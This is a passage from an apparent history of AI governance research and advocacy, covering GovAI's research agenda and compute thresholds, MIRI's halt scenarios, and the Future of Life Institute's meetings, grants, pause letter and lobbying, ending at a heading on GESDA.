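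Dafoe compares the agenda's three parts to three tasks in planning a city: knowing the price and strength of steel, understanding what developers and residents want, and drawing the ideal plan.

| Part | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Will powerful abilities arrive together or one by one? How far does AI improve with more computing power? Could outsiders check that a system is safe? |
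| AI politics | Will AI surveillance make dictatorships more durable? When might a state take control of AI research? What could start an international race, and how could countries end it? |
| AI ideal governance | Which values do different peoples share? What institution could stop dangerous projects without becoming a tyranny? |

These questions follow from beliefs about AI that were unusual among political scientists in 2018. Dafoe thought AI would probably surpass people at most important tasks within the century. He cited a survey of AI researchers, which he had co-written, that implied about a 10 per cent chance of radical change within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty, but warned that the respondents were not known to be good forecasters. The agenda also describes a hypothetical laboratory that realises, a year after the agenda was written, that it could build superhuman systems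 in 6 to 24 months. Dafoe wanted to know what advice anyone could give that laboratory and its government.

The expectation of rapid progress has held up well. Dafoe noted in 2018 that AI still failed apparently simple common-sense questions, but language models learned to answer them within a few years. Dafoe's suggestion that cooperation might be easier than in past arms races has held up less well. It rested partly on the relatively cooperative relationship between China and the West, though the agenda also mentions their trade war.

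Dafoe lists four routes to catastrophe: durable totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems with the wrong goals, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they value. Dafoe thinks good institutions might be nearly enough to prevent all four, and that without them only a "technical miracle" might be enough. On this view, political science is central to AI risk, and safety is not purely an engineering problem.

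### Why races get so much attention

Several of the political questions depend on how much safety costs, because a developer gains more by skipping it when it costs more. Dafoe distinguishes three cases. In the easy case, making a system safe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing it. In the medium case it adds 10 to 100 per cent, and in the hard case safety costs more than the system itself.

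Suppose two equally capable laboratories can each test a new system thoroughly or rush it out. The winner's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it was tested and a 15 per cent chance if it was rushed. Each laboratory values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one rushes, it is certain to win and expects 0.85 × 100 = 85, while its rival expects 17. If both rush, each expects 51. Each laboratory expects more from rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, although both would prefer the result if both tested.

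A laboratory far enough ahead to test and still win would do so, since 95 is better than 85. Dafoe therefore asks whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He does not treat the answer as settled, and cites an economic model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

The payoffs also matter. If the winner had promised to share the benefits, so that losing was worth 90, each laboratory would test as long as it knew its rival was testing too. FHI researchers later proposed a "windfall clause" under which AI companies would commit to sharing extreme profits.

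Dafoe considers four kinds of international body for making sure that rivals comply. The weakest would only set safety standards, and he thinks it is almost certainly worth creating. A stronger one would also carry out inspections and rule on violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology. The stronger the body, the more it matters who controls it, which raises the questions about tyranny again.

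### What the agenda did for the field

Sandberg writes that with Dafoe's programme and agenda the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". GovAI (2018) called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt to date. Both are insiders' judgements. The agenda gave newcomers a reading list and a division of labour, and showed specialists in arms control or constitutional design which of their skills were useful. Dafoe deliberately gave no order of priority, and advised researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected. These criteria are close to FHI's own and familiar to effective altruists, whom Dafoe names among the intended readers.

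Funders and companies also had some influence on the text. Dafoe lists Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among the people whose comments helped most. He also borrows Karnofsky's comparison of AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, although the agenda's definition of "transformative AI" covers smaller changes too. Open Philanthropy was one of the group's main funders. This does not show that it dictated any of the agenda's questions, but Dafoe and Open Philanthropy clearly shared a view of the problem.

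### Four hundred questions about avoiding extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, worked mainly on technical AI safety before turning towards policy in 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of its governance team, list about 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They believe that companies will soon build AI that surpasses people at everything strategically important, that nobody knows how to control it, and that the default result is human extinction.

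They organise their questions around four ways the world could respond, and rate the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" and halt advanced AI | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
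| Countries slow one another by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which largely determine the questions that follow. Because they rate the halt safest, most of the agenda concerns how to achieve it.

Dafoe and MIRI's researchers therefore ask different questions about the same subjects. Dafoe wants to measure how computing power contributes to progress, while Barnett and Scher ask which computers inspectors would need to monitor after a halt. Dafoe also asks how much it matters which country leads, whereas Barnett and Scher ask how an American national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. Dafoe includes unemployment and inequality, which are not among the four risks in MIRI's table.

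MIRI's narrower approach has an advantage, because a researcher can turn "how can governments monitor the computers they know about?" into a project more easily than "what are humanity's common values?" But an agenda built around one policy will produce more evidence about how to carry it out than about whether it is right. Barnett and Scher partly answer this objection by arguing that even people who doubt the danger of extinction should want the ability to stop AI development, since the same controls would help against terrorism and other threats.

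Dafoe's first route to catastrophe gives a reason for caution, because a body able to find and shut down every large AI project would hold a dangerous amount of power. Barnett and Scher take this into account, rating the risk of lock-in under a halt at least as high as under light regulation. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape control, since a powerful inspectorate is an acceptable risk if extinction is the default outcome but could be the greater danger if extinction is a remote possibility.

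Barnett and Scher name two works from 2024 as the closest to their own, and Dafoe's agenda isn't one of them. GovAI researchers helped write one of the two, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, so Dafoe's influence on MIRI's list was probably indirect.

### GovAI after Oxford

The governance team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, then handled its legal and financial affairs. GovAI became fully independent in 2024, with its own board and with companies in the United States and Britain. Its staff grew from about 20 at the start of that year to 40 at the end of 2025, whereas FHI could not hire anyone in its last four years. Interest in AI also grew greatly in this period, so leaving Oxford explains only part of the difference.

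Some ties to the university survived. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Robert Trager both as GovAI's lead on international governance and as co-director of an AI governance initiative at the Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding. Ord works at the same initiative and sits on GovAI's board.

GovAI's work has become more practical. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) lists six main lines of research: companies' risk management, threats from AI models, American policy, economics, regulation and AI agents. None of them is mainly about ideal global institutions, which Dafoe had already called the least developed part of the agenda. A group that wants officials to use its work soon has less reason to spend years designing such institutions.

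GovAI also trains people for the field. Its main fellowship lasts three months, and each fellow completes a supervised research project. GovAI (2025) reports that applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, when it took 36 fellows. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications, and its annual report gives two counts of the fellows it took, 81 and 74. It also gives researchers one-year posts and lends some of them to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD.

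Former fellows and scholars have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the US Senate, and to RAND, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Those who answered a survey estimated, on average, that the fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by half. These estimates are weak evidence, because gratitude may bias fellows' answers, they can't know what they would have done otherwise, and anyone chosen from thousands of applicants was likely to do well anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative.

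Jade Leung's career shows a clearer route into government. Leung was at FHI when the governance programme began, later worked at OpenAI, and by November 2025 was both the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Its named donors in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and other people gave through donation websites. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million, almost a quarter of that year's spending. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records a smaller grant of $441,613 for building the field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended both grants.

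GovAI is therefore no longer subject to a faculty that could stop it from hiring, but it now depends on a few donors, and losing the largest would force it to shrink. It acknowledged this dependence in its report for 2024, saying that it wanted to rely less on a "relatively small number of donors".

### Computing thresholds, from papers to law

Regulators can't easily tell in advance which AI models will be dangerous, but they can ask how much computation was used to train one. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

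In his agenda, Dafoe listed computing power among the main inputs to AI progress and asked how well people could measure it. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and mentioned 10²⁶ operations as one possible threshold. Three months later President Biden's executive order on AI, on which RAND also advised, required companies to report on models above that figure. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used 10²⁶ in a law passed later that year.

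The matching American figures suggest that officials knew the paper or had talked to people who did. They could also have chosen the number independently, since it is a round figure just above that of the largest models of the time. The EU's different threshold suggests that the general idea was more influential than any particular number.

GovAI's best-known publication on the subject, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in February 2024, too late to have inspired the executive order. Its lead authors included Girish Sastry and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, and Anderljung and Lennart Heim of GovAI. The paper argues that computing power suits regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the chips. It also warns that careless controls could damage privacy and centralise power.

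*Frontier AI Regulation* also had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies that its proposals would regulate. These co-authors knew how developers train models, which outsiders often do not, but their employers had a stake in where the threshold was set. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations placed little burden on those companies at first, because no model known in 2023 exceeded it. But a threshold also exempts small competitors and puts later burdens on the largest developers, so it does not simply serve the companies' interests.

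GovAI has conflicts of its own. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for models that pose systemic risk, while GovAI was advising companies on the safety policies that such rules cover. Its former fellows work at some of those companies. Until 2024 its advisory board included Dafoe, who had moved to Google DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder. These conflicts don't make the research wrong, and GovAI has published a rubric for grading the companies' policies. But independent researchers should check its advice, especially where it would suit the companies.

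The threshold is also becoming a poorer guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which may put it below the threshold. They can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. GovAI's researchers have studied this second problem.

### The complaint about present harms

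Some researchers object that agendas like these direct money and attention to imagined catastrophes while AI is already hurting people. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They pointed to exploited workers, companies' use of other people's data, and power concentrated in a few hands.

One passage in Dafoe's agenda illustrates the complaint. After Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company removed the gorilla category. Dafoe mentions this to show that a quick patch will not work for more advanced systems. The technical point is fair, but he leaves the insult to the people in the photographs out of his argument.

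Dafoe responded in advance to criticism of the focus on extreme risks. He argued that these risks are often more urgent to anticipate and that markets are less likely to deal with them, though focusing on them does not necessarily mean that they are likely or matter most. He added that many present problems are "lite" versions of future ones, so solving them now would set useful precedents while the stakes are low.

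That reply is convincing for surveillance and autonomous weapons, where the same rules could restrain both today's systems and stronger ones. It is much less convincing for a family wrongly refused benefits by a faulty program. Researchers may learn nothing about superintelligence from that family's case, and they would overlook it if they valued work on present harms mainly as practice for later ones.

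Supporters of work on extreme risks can also argue from expected harm. In a GovAI report of December 2025, Luca Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The estimate assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The increase would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify serious attention even if such an attack never happens. But Righetti stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain, whereas investigators can often document present harms case by case.

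The claim that extreme risks are neglected has weakened since 2018, when Dafoe called scholarly attention to the AI revolution negligible. The European AI & Society Fund supports 60 organisations, some of which campaign against harms to marginalised communities. Its *Annual report 2025* records €3.5 million in grants that year, and GovAI alone spent more than twice as much. The comparison is rough, because other donors also pay for work on present harms and GovAI now studies matters such as jobs and the productivity of lawyers. Still, a researcher who applied Dafoe's test of neglectedness today might well choose to work on present harms, such as families being refused benefits.

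## The Future of Life Institute

GovAI tries to influence governments mainly through research and the people it trains, while the Future of Life Institute relies more on private meetings and public statements. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the institute's founding to March 2014 and names five founders: Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

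The founders were interested in AI before they had a large donor. In April 2014, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in an article that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) lists the article in a chronology of the field. Elon Musk gave $10 million nine months after the article, so his gift enlarged an agenda the institute already had.

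### The Puerto Rico meeting

On 2–5 January 2015 the institute brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute's account of the meeting, lists an organising committee of 11, including Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. The guests included Musk, Nick Bostrom, Ilya Sutskever, and Neil Jacobstein, who had led the revision of the Foresight Guidelines. None of the listed speakers or panellists worked for a government. Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped fund and organise the meeting.

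The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. Company scientists had reason to be careful, because the press often illustrated stories about AI risk with killer robots. That year, Tegmark complained that the plot of the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues.

The programme also made it easier for people to disagree. On the second full day, the speakers spent the morning discussing when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers asked them to leave its goals and ethics until late afternoon. Each day's lunch break included more than two hours for small groups on the beach. A sceptic could therefore spend much of the meeting on economics, law or timing without having to accept that AI might be catastrophic.

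An open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January, and a day later the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds. The signatories agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely. The letter did not seek or bring about any change in law. It was easy for a company researcher to sign because it called for more research without asking for limits on anyone's work.

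Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI eleven months after the meeting. The timing doesn't show that the meeting led to OpenAI's founding, but an organisation that introduces ambitious engineers and investors to one another can't control what they do next.

### The 2015 grants

Musk announced the $10 million on 15 January. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. The open letter's clearest effect was on Musk himself, who gave it as his reason for donating: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

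*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would receive about $7 million. Several projects dealt with governance. Heather Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", and Oxford and Cambridge received money for a joint centre on AI policy. Other teams worked on how AI systems could learn human preferences or explain their decisions.

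Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) shows how a donor's terms can affect the choice of projects. The institute could spend $6 million of Musk's money in this round, but only $2 million in each of three years. If it had awarded the first year's $2 million to one-year projects, it would have had $4 million for later years and no projects to spend it on. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, partly so that shorter projects could go ahead, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

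Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results but had some complaints. It found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute had led it to expect. The institute was asking it for money while advising it on how to spend that money, and Open Philanthropy thought this sometimes made clear communication harder. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have discouraged some leading laboratories. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

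Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first round. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed this and other ties to applicants, which is more than many funders do.

The grants had a clearer effect on governance research than on governance itself. Open Philanthropy described them as the first grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. It thought it fairly likely that some of the teams would have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would have.

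### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. This time it wanted a text that the participants would endorse. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. Staff collected opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports and reduced them to a list of principles.
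2. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list substantially.
3. Small groups at the meeting discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. All the participants then voted on every version, and the institute kept only those with at least 90 per cent support.

Twenty-three principles remained at the end of the process. It resembled a Delphi study, except that the participants met partway through to argue face to face, and the organisers wanted agreement on a text instead of a forecast.

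A threshold of 90 per cent gives small groups a veto. In a meeting of 100 people, any 11 can remove a principle. If 20 of them work for AI companies, 11 of those 20 could remove a rule their employers disliked. Naming a responsible party, setting a deadline or creating a penalty gives somebody a reason to object, so such details tend to disappear. One surviving principle is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", with no indication of who should avoid it or how.

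High support for each principle also doesn't mean high support for the whole list. If exactly 90 per cent of participants backed each of the 23 and their objections were unrelated, the share who accepted all of them would be 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent. The real share was probably higher, because some people object to many more things than others do.

A vote also can't record the voter's doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming a fixed upper limit on AI's future abilities. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

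The institute collected more endorsements after the meeting. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, and its later resolution, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), reproduces all 23. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the principles are meant to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives. Such resolutions express the legislature's opinion and impose no duties on companies.

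The effect on companies is just as hard to find. One principle is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Researchers from the leading laboratories endorsed it, but within six years the laboratories were racing one another.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The institute was still a small charity in 2020, when it spent less than $500,000 and paid none of its officers. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a very large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Shiba Inu's creators had sent him about half the supply without being asked.

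Wikipedia puts the institute's endowment that year at $665.8 million, close to the $670.5 million in contributions listed in *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's summary of the institute's tax filings. Selling so much of a thinly traded currency pushes its price down, and the institute recorded a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. If nearly all of this loss was on Buterin's tokens, they raised roughly $540 million.

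| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

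In 2022 the institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments and gave $372.7 million to other charities, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. Its investment losses over the two years equalled about 41 per cent of the contributions recorded in 2021.

The table misleadingly makes the institute look almost poor again after 2022. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, the audited accounts for 2025, show that $45.2 million of that year's income came from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate charity whose board includes the institute's executive director. According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and such funds covered the gap between the institute's income and spending in 2025. The most likely explanation is that much of the gift moved to Lightcone in 2022 and returns each year as grants.

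The institute, which had once depended on Musk's donations, used the money to grow from a group of volunteers into a professional organisation with more than 35 staff. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on its own personnel.

The gift had no conditions, and Buterin has no say in the institute's decisions. In March 2026 he criticised the institute publicly, after raising his concerns privately several times. According to CoinDesk (2026), he thought that the institute had moved away from the approach he believed in and was uneasy about how it used its money. Because the gift was unconditional, he could only object. The gift protects the institute's independence, but also means that it needn't convince any outsider that its campaigns are working.

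### The pause letter

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

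During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large AI systems and computing centres, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It didn't ask anyone to stop AI research in general, and most companies that used or developed AI could have carried on as before.

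The letter was short and contained little technical argument, unlike the long report that accompanied scientists' warning on mirror life in 2024. Its force came largely from its signatories. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, write that the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. They report more than 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but the institute's public count later stood at about 33,000. Some early signatures, including Xi Jinping's, were fake.

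Neither the signature count nor the vote at Asilomar shows what share of AI researchers agreed with the institute. The signature count leaves out people who refused to sign. The total number of voters at Asilomar is known, but the institute had chosen them.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, its next large model. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He gave no sign that the letter was the reason, and criticised it for lacking technical detail.

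The political response was stronger. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, replied to the institute with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed much more political attention, and they asked for an international summit. Britain held one in November. The institute's letter probably helped to put AI on politicians' agendas, though ChatGPT had been doing the same since its release the previous November.

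### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, tried to find out what signatories meant by signing. They emailed 143 of them, including the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The people who replied may have differed from those who didn't, and the paper was coursework, but few other researchers asked the signatories directly.

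Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

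Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development wanted it to draw attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful despite the race between them, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. James Koppel, one of the few who worried mainly about extinction, would have done a lot to persuade even one person to take that risk more seriously.

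All of them thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market, but they differed on the remedy. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone, while several others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but poor evidence that they supported a pause. The institute offered the pause letter as a finished text, so someone who disliked half of it had to sign the whole letter or not sign at all. At Asilomar, an objector could vote against one sentence and keep the other 22.

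### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The institute's work in Brussels was less visible but probably had more effect on the law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated systems by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. If a small firm built a hiring tool on a large company's model, most of the duties would fall on the small firm, which might be unable to inspect the model.

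From 2021 the institute argued that the model's developer should have duties too, while large technology companies wanted responsibility to fall mainly on the firms that put a model to a risky use. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, said that the institute had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts over the previous year and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Most people agreed that the institute had been effective.

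The final Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Unlike the Asilomar Principles, they are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

The institute's influence on this outcome is harder to judge. ChatGPT would eventually have forced legislators to deal with general-purpose models. But EU governments had mostly written their joint position, which already covered such systems, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave most politicians a reason to care about the subject. Others also pressed for including these models. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru and dozens of other researchers, many of them more concerned with present harms, published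 their own case for doing so. When France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with self-regulation late that year, legislators in the European Parliament resisted. The institute probably got the issue addressed earlier, but others did much of the work of keeping it in the Act.

### Ratings of AI companies

In December 2024 the institute began publishing the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of independent experts gives AI companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and planning for AI that could escape control. The panel uses evidence that the institute's staff collect from public documents and a questionnaire.

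| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F |

Most of the grades rose between the two editions, but this isn't good evidence that the companies became safer, because the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed the panel. In July no company got higher than a D for planning against existential risk. That result depends partly on the judges' beliefs, because a judge who thinks nobody knows how to control superhuman AI will fail every company trying to build it. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the pause letter, were on the first panel.

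Ratings can still embarrass companies into disclosing more. In the July edition, OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, but it did so after journalists exposed restrictive clauses in its agreements with departing staff, so the press deserves most of the credit. The ratings make companies easier to compare, which could help an investor or regulator, but there is no clear case of a company changing a safety practice because of its grade.

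### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a statement much shorter than the pause letter. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be done "safely and controllably".

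The institute demanded more than it had in 2023, but the statement was only about thirty words long, which gave people less to object to. The signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Three days before the statement, the institute had published a poll in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development.

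The short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence also leaves out most of what a legislator would need. It isn't clear who would decide that scientists agreed, or how a regulator could recognise superintelligence before somebody built it. The pause letter at least set a limit at GPT-4, although that was hard to apply to a model that hadn't finished training. No government has adopted the ban, and no leading company has agreed to one.

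### Campaigns in 2026

The institute then tried to turn this odd alliance into a lasting campaign. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) describes a secret conference in New Orleans in early January, apparently of 2026 (the article gives 2025). The roughly 90 leaders who attended learned who else was coming only when they arrived. Secrecy had allowed experts to speak freely in Puerto Rico in 2015, and in New Orleans it may also have spared activists from explaining to their own side why they were meeting the other.

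A campaign called Protect What's Human followed, with $8 million of advertising and a declaration signed by more than 700 public figures. Despite his criticism of the institute, Buterin was "heartened" by the declaration because it united conservatives, progressives and libertarians. The campaign resembles ordinary politics more than foresight, and the institute could not have afforded it before 2021.

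In February Tegmark responded to a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic by urging legislators to set legal limits on the use of AI, so that the limits wouldn't depend on a company's internal policy. In March Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. These measures are modest, but the institute's role is unusually easy to establish because DeSantis named it as a partner when he ordered them.

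The institute also continued the campaign on autonomous weapons that it had begun with an open letter in 2015. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty. On 21 November governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, but left open whether they would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Governments had been discussing the subject for 13 years, and the Red Cross and many other groups had also campaigned for a treaty, so the institute can claim only part of the credit.

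### Objections and replies

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues criticised the pause letter for neglecting present harms, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that the speculative dangers it described hid real ones. The institute can reply that the letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and that it has funded work on present problems, including a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews also support its case, because many of the signatories were worried mainly about misinformation, fraud, unemployment or badly paid data workers.

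Those interviews also support the critics. The public heard that tens of thousands of people feared losing control of civilisation, but many of the experts had signed for other reasons. The two camps wanted similar rules for general-purpose models, which suggests that attention to distant risks needn't distract from present ones. Distraction is a greater danger with a short public letter, where one alarming sentence can take up most of the coverage.

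Musk's involvement is more awkward because he signed the pause letter after incorporating an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, and a pause would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI. Reuters reported at the time that the EU's transparency register showed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder, although by then Buterin's gift was many times larger than Musk's $10 million. The institute now refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's, and says that no past or present donor other than Tallinn influences its positions. Musk's motives have no bearing on whether a pause was wise, and most of the other signatories had no rival company to build. But Musk's commercial interest, like any signatory's, should have been obvious to readers, and it wasn't.

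Tallinn has a more lasting conflict of interest. Tallinn has donated to the institute and been a director since it began, but also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. The institute says that Tallinn has one of five votes and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The institute has called for a ban on what those companies are trying to build, which is fairly good evidence that Tallinn's investments don't control its agenda.

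Pueyo objects that a small circle of experts and rich people has treated superintelligence as a technical problem for them to manage, leaving out the public and the economic system that drives the technology. Pueyo also mentions a view that Musk's 2015 gift was a "pre-emptive strike" against hostile public opinion, which could have made AI less profitable. The objection fits the closed meetings of 2015 and 2017 quite well. It applies much less to the later campaigns, which try to stir up public opinion against the companies, although a small group still writes the texts.

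The simplest objection to the pause letter is that no pause followed. Peter Reiner, a signatory at the University of British Columbia, thought that the letter had given companies "some cover" to be cautious and had probably slowed them, though he admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who also signed, doubted that people with a chance to build AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. The companies' conduct since then supports Perilli's view. Most of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study would not count this as failure, since they had wanted attention and got it. But the institute had asked for a pause, and companies that ignore a call nearly everybody expects them to ignore may learn that they can safely ignore the next one.

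## The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator

Swiss authorities set up the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) in 2019 to promote Geneva, which is home to the UN's European headquarters and many other international bodies. According to GESDA's *Our mission*, it was founded to "ensure that Switzerland and Geneva remain a prime location for multilateralism". Unlike the Future of Life Institute, which began with a worry about AI, GESDA was not founded with a particular technology in mind.

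GESDA finds its subjects by asking scientists what they expect to happen in their own fields. It publishes the answers in the Science Breakthrough Radar, which has had five editions since 2021. The Foresight Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute chose their technologies much less systematically.

### A partly private foundation

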